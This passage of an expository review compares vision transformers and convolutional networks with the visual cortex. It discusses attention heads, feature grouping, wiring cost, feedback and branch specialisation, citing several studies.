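Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) address the question about heads more directly in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*. They trained four captioning models, each pairing a ViT or convolutional image encoder with one of two text decoders. They then used the models' attention maps to predict activity in four broad brain regions, measured in scans of eight people. The maps predicted activity in early visual, ventral and lateral cortex better than in parietal cortex, which neuroscientists often associate with the control of attention. Models with convolutional encoders predicted brain activity better than those with ViTs.

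The heads in this study are in the decoder, which reads from the ViT while writing a caption. For each decoder with several heads, Christian and colleagues used the one head, out of 32, that best matched human gaze. This let them compare architectures, but not test whether one head matched ventral cortex and another parietal cortex. Such a test would have to fit every head to every region and check on new images whether different heads best fit different regions.

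Comparing brain regions with the heads' outputs would be more informative than comparing them with attention maps, since a head might match a region only because both respond to the main object's location.

### Features, groupings and causes

Describing a network as "like the brain" often combines three separate claims: that the network has similar features, that it groups them in a similar way, and that the groups form for similar reasons.

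There is plenty of evidence that artificial and biological visual systems have similar features. Yamamoto and colleagues note that many filters in a ViT's patch embedding resemble the orientation-selective cells of V1. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* found that networks with different architectures predicted activity in inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, equally well once researchers had trained them and fitted their features to the brain data. Fitting alone improved the match by 124%.

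A good fit to brain activity does not show whether a layer's features are grouped by branch. The usual method predicts brain activity from a weighted sum of the layer's units. Relabelling which branch each unit belongs to would not change the prediction, because each unit would keep the same weight. A network with all its colour units in one branch could therefore get the same score as a network with colour units spread across every branch.

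Showing that a network groups features as the cortex does requires evidence that features located together in the cortex are also located together in the network. There is such evidence for colour and orientation in AlexNet and V2, and for larger regions in topographic networks. In ViTs, the clusters in DINO resemble the way people separate figures from background. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) reports evidence that patches with the strongest affinity tend to lie on the same object. Both of these ViT findings concern parts of an image rather than types of feature.

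The claim that models and brains specialise for the same reasons is the hardest to support, because two systems can develop the same grouping for different reasons. AlexNet has two halves because its graphics cards had too little memory, and no such limit shaped V2. Experiments that change one cause at a time are the best evidence available. The two-pathway network shows that separation and a predictive objective can together produce two streams in a model, but not that mice acquire their streams that way.

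### Distance, wiring and development

In a brain, a connection between distant neurons needs a longer fibre, which takes up more space and uses more energy, so it is an advantage for neurons that communicate often to be close together. A standard ViT has no equivalent constraint. Its heads and neurons are numbered but have no physical positions, and every head can read from the whole residual stream.

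For example, suppose two colour units (C) connect to each other, two edge units (E) connect to each other, and all four stand in a row one millimetre apart. The connections total 2 mm in the order C, C, E, E and 4 mm in the order C, E, C, E. Both arrangements compute the same function, so an ordinary training loss is the same for both, but a loss that penalises connection length is lower for the first.

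Attention heads give a ViT another reason to group features. A head uses one set of attention weights for everything it copies, so the features it copies must come from the same places in the image. This could favour grouping by place over grouping by type, since an object's colour, outline and texture are found in the same patches. Colour and edges would need separate heads only if gathering them from different patches helped. This is a conjecture, but it fits the clusters for faces, figures and background better than a wiring cost would.

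The cortex also has connections from later areas back to earlier ones, which a standard ViT lacks. Yamamoto and colleagues argue that the class token provides something similar, because it sends queries to the patches and receives their values. They concede that it does not send signals back through several layers to the input. The token's queries select information within a single layer, whereas feedback in the brain can change how earlier areas respond.

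In a comment published with *Branch Specialization*, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes write that many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanism in order to specialise. They were struck that branches in the convolutional networks specialised reliably without branch-specific rules. If the brain works the same way, genes might not have to specify that one stream handles objects and the other handles location. The critical step in development could be separating the pathways, after which experience would give them different roles.

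Nolan and Hawes also point to differences between brains and branched networks. Neurons in separate brain circuits are tuned to respond differently to their inputs, and Nolan and Hawes wonder whether tuning each branch of a network separately would improve it. They suggest comparing the effects of disabling parts of a branched network with those of switching off the corresponding neurons in animals.

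Their argument makes it less surprising that ViTs do not split cleanly. Heads are not assigned individual functions either, but they stay separate for only one attention step. If lasting separation is what allows parts to specialise, a standard ViT lacks the condition shared by AlexNet's halves, the two-pathway network and the streams of the cortex.
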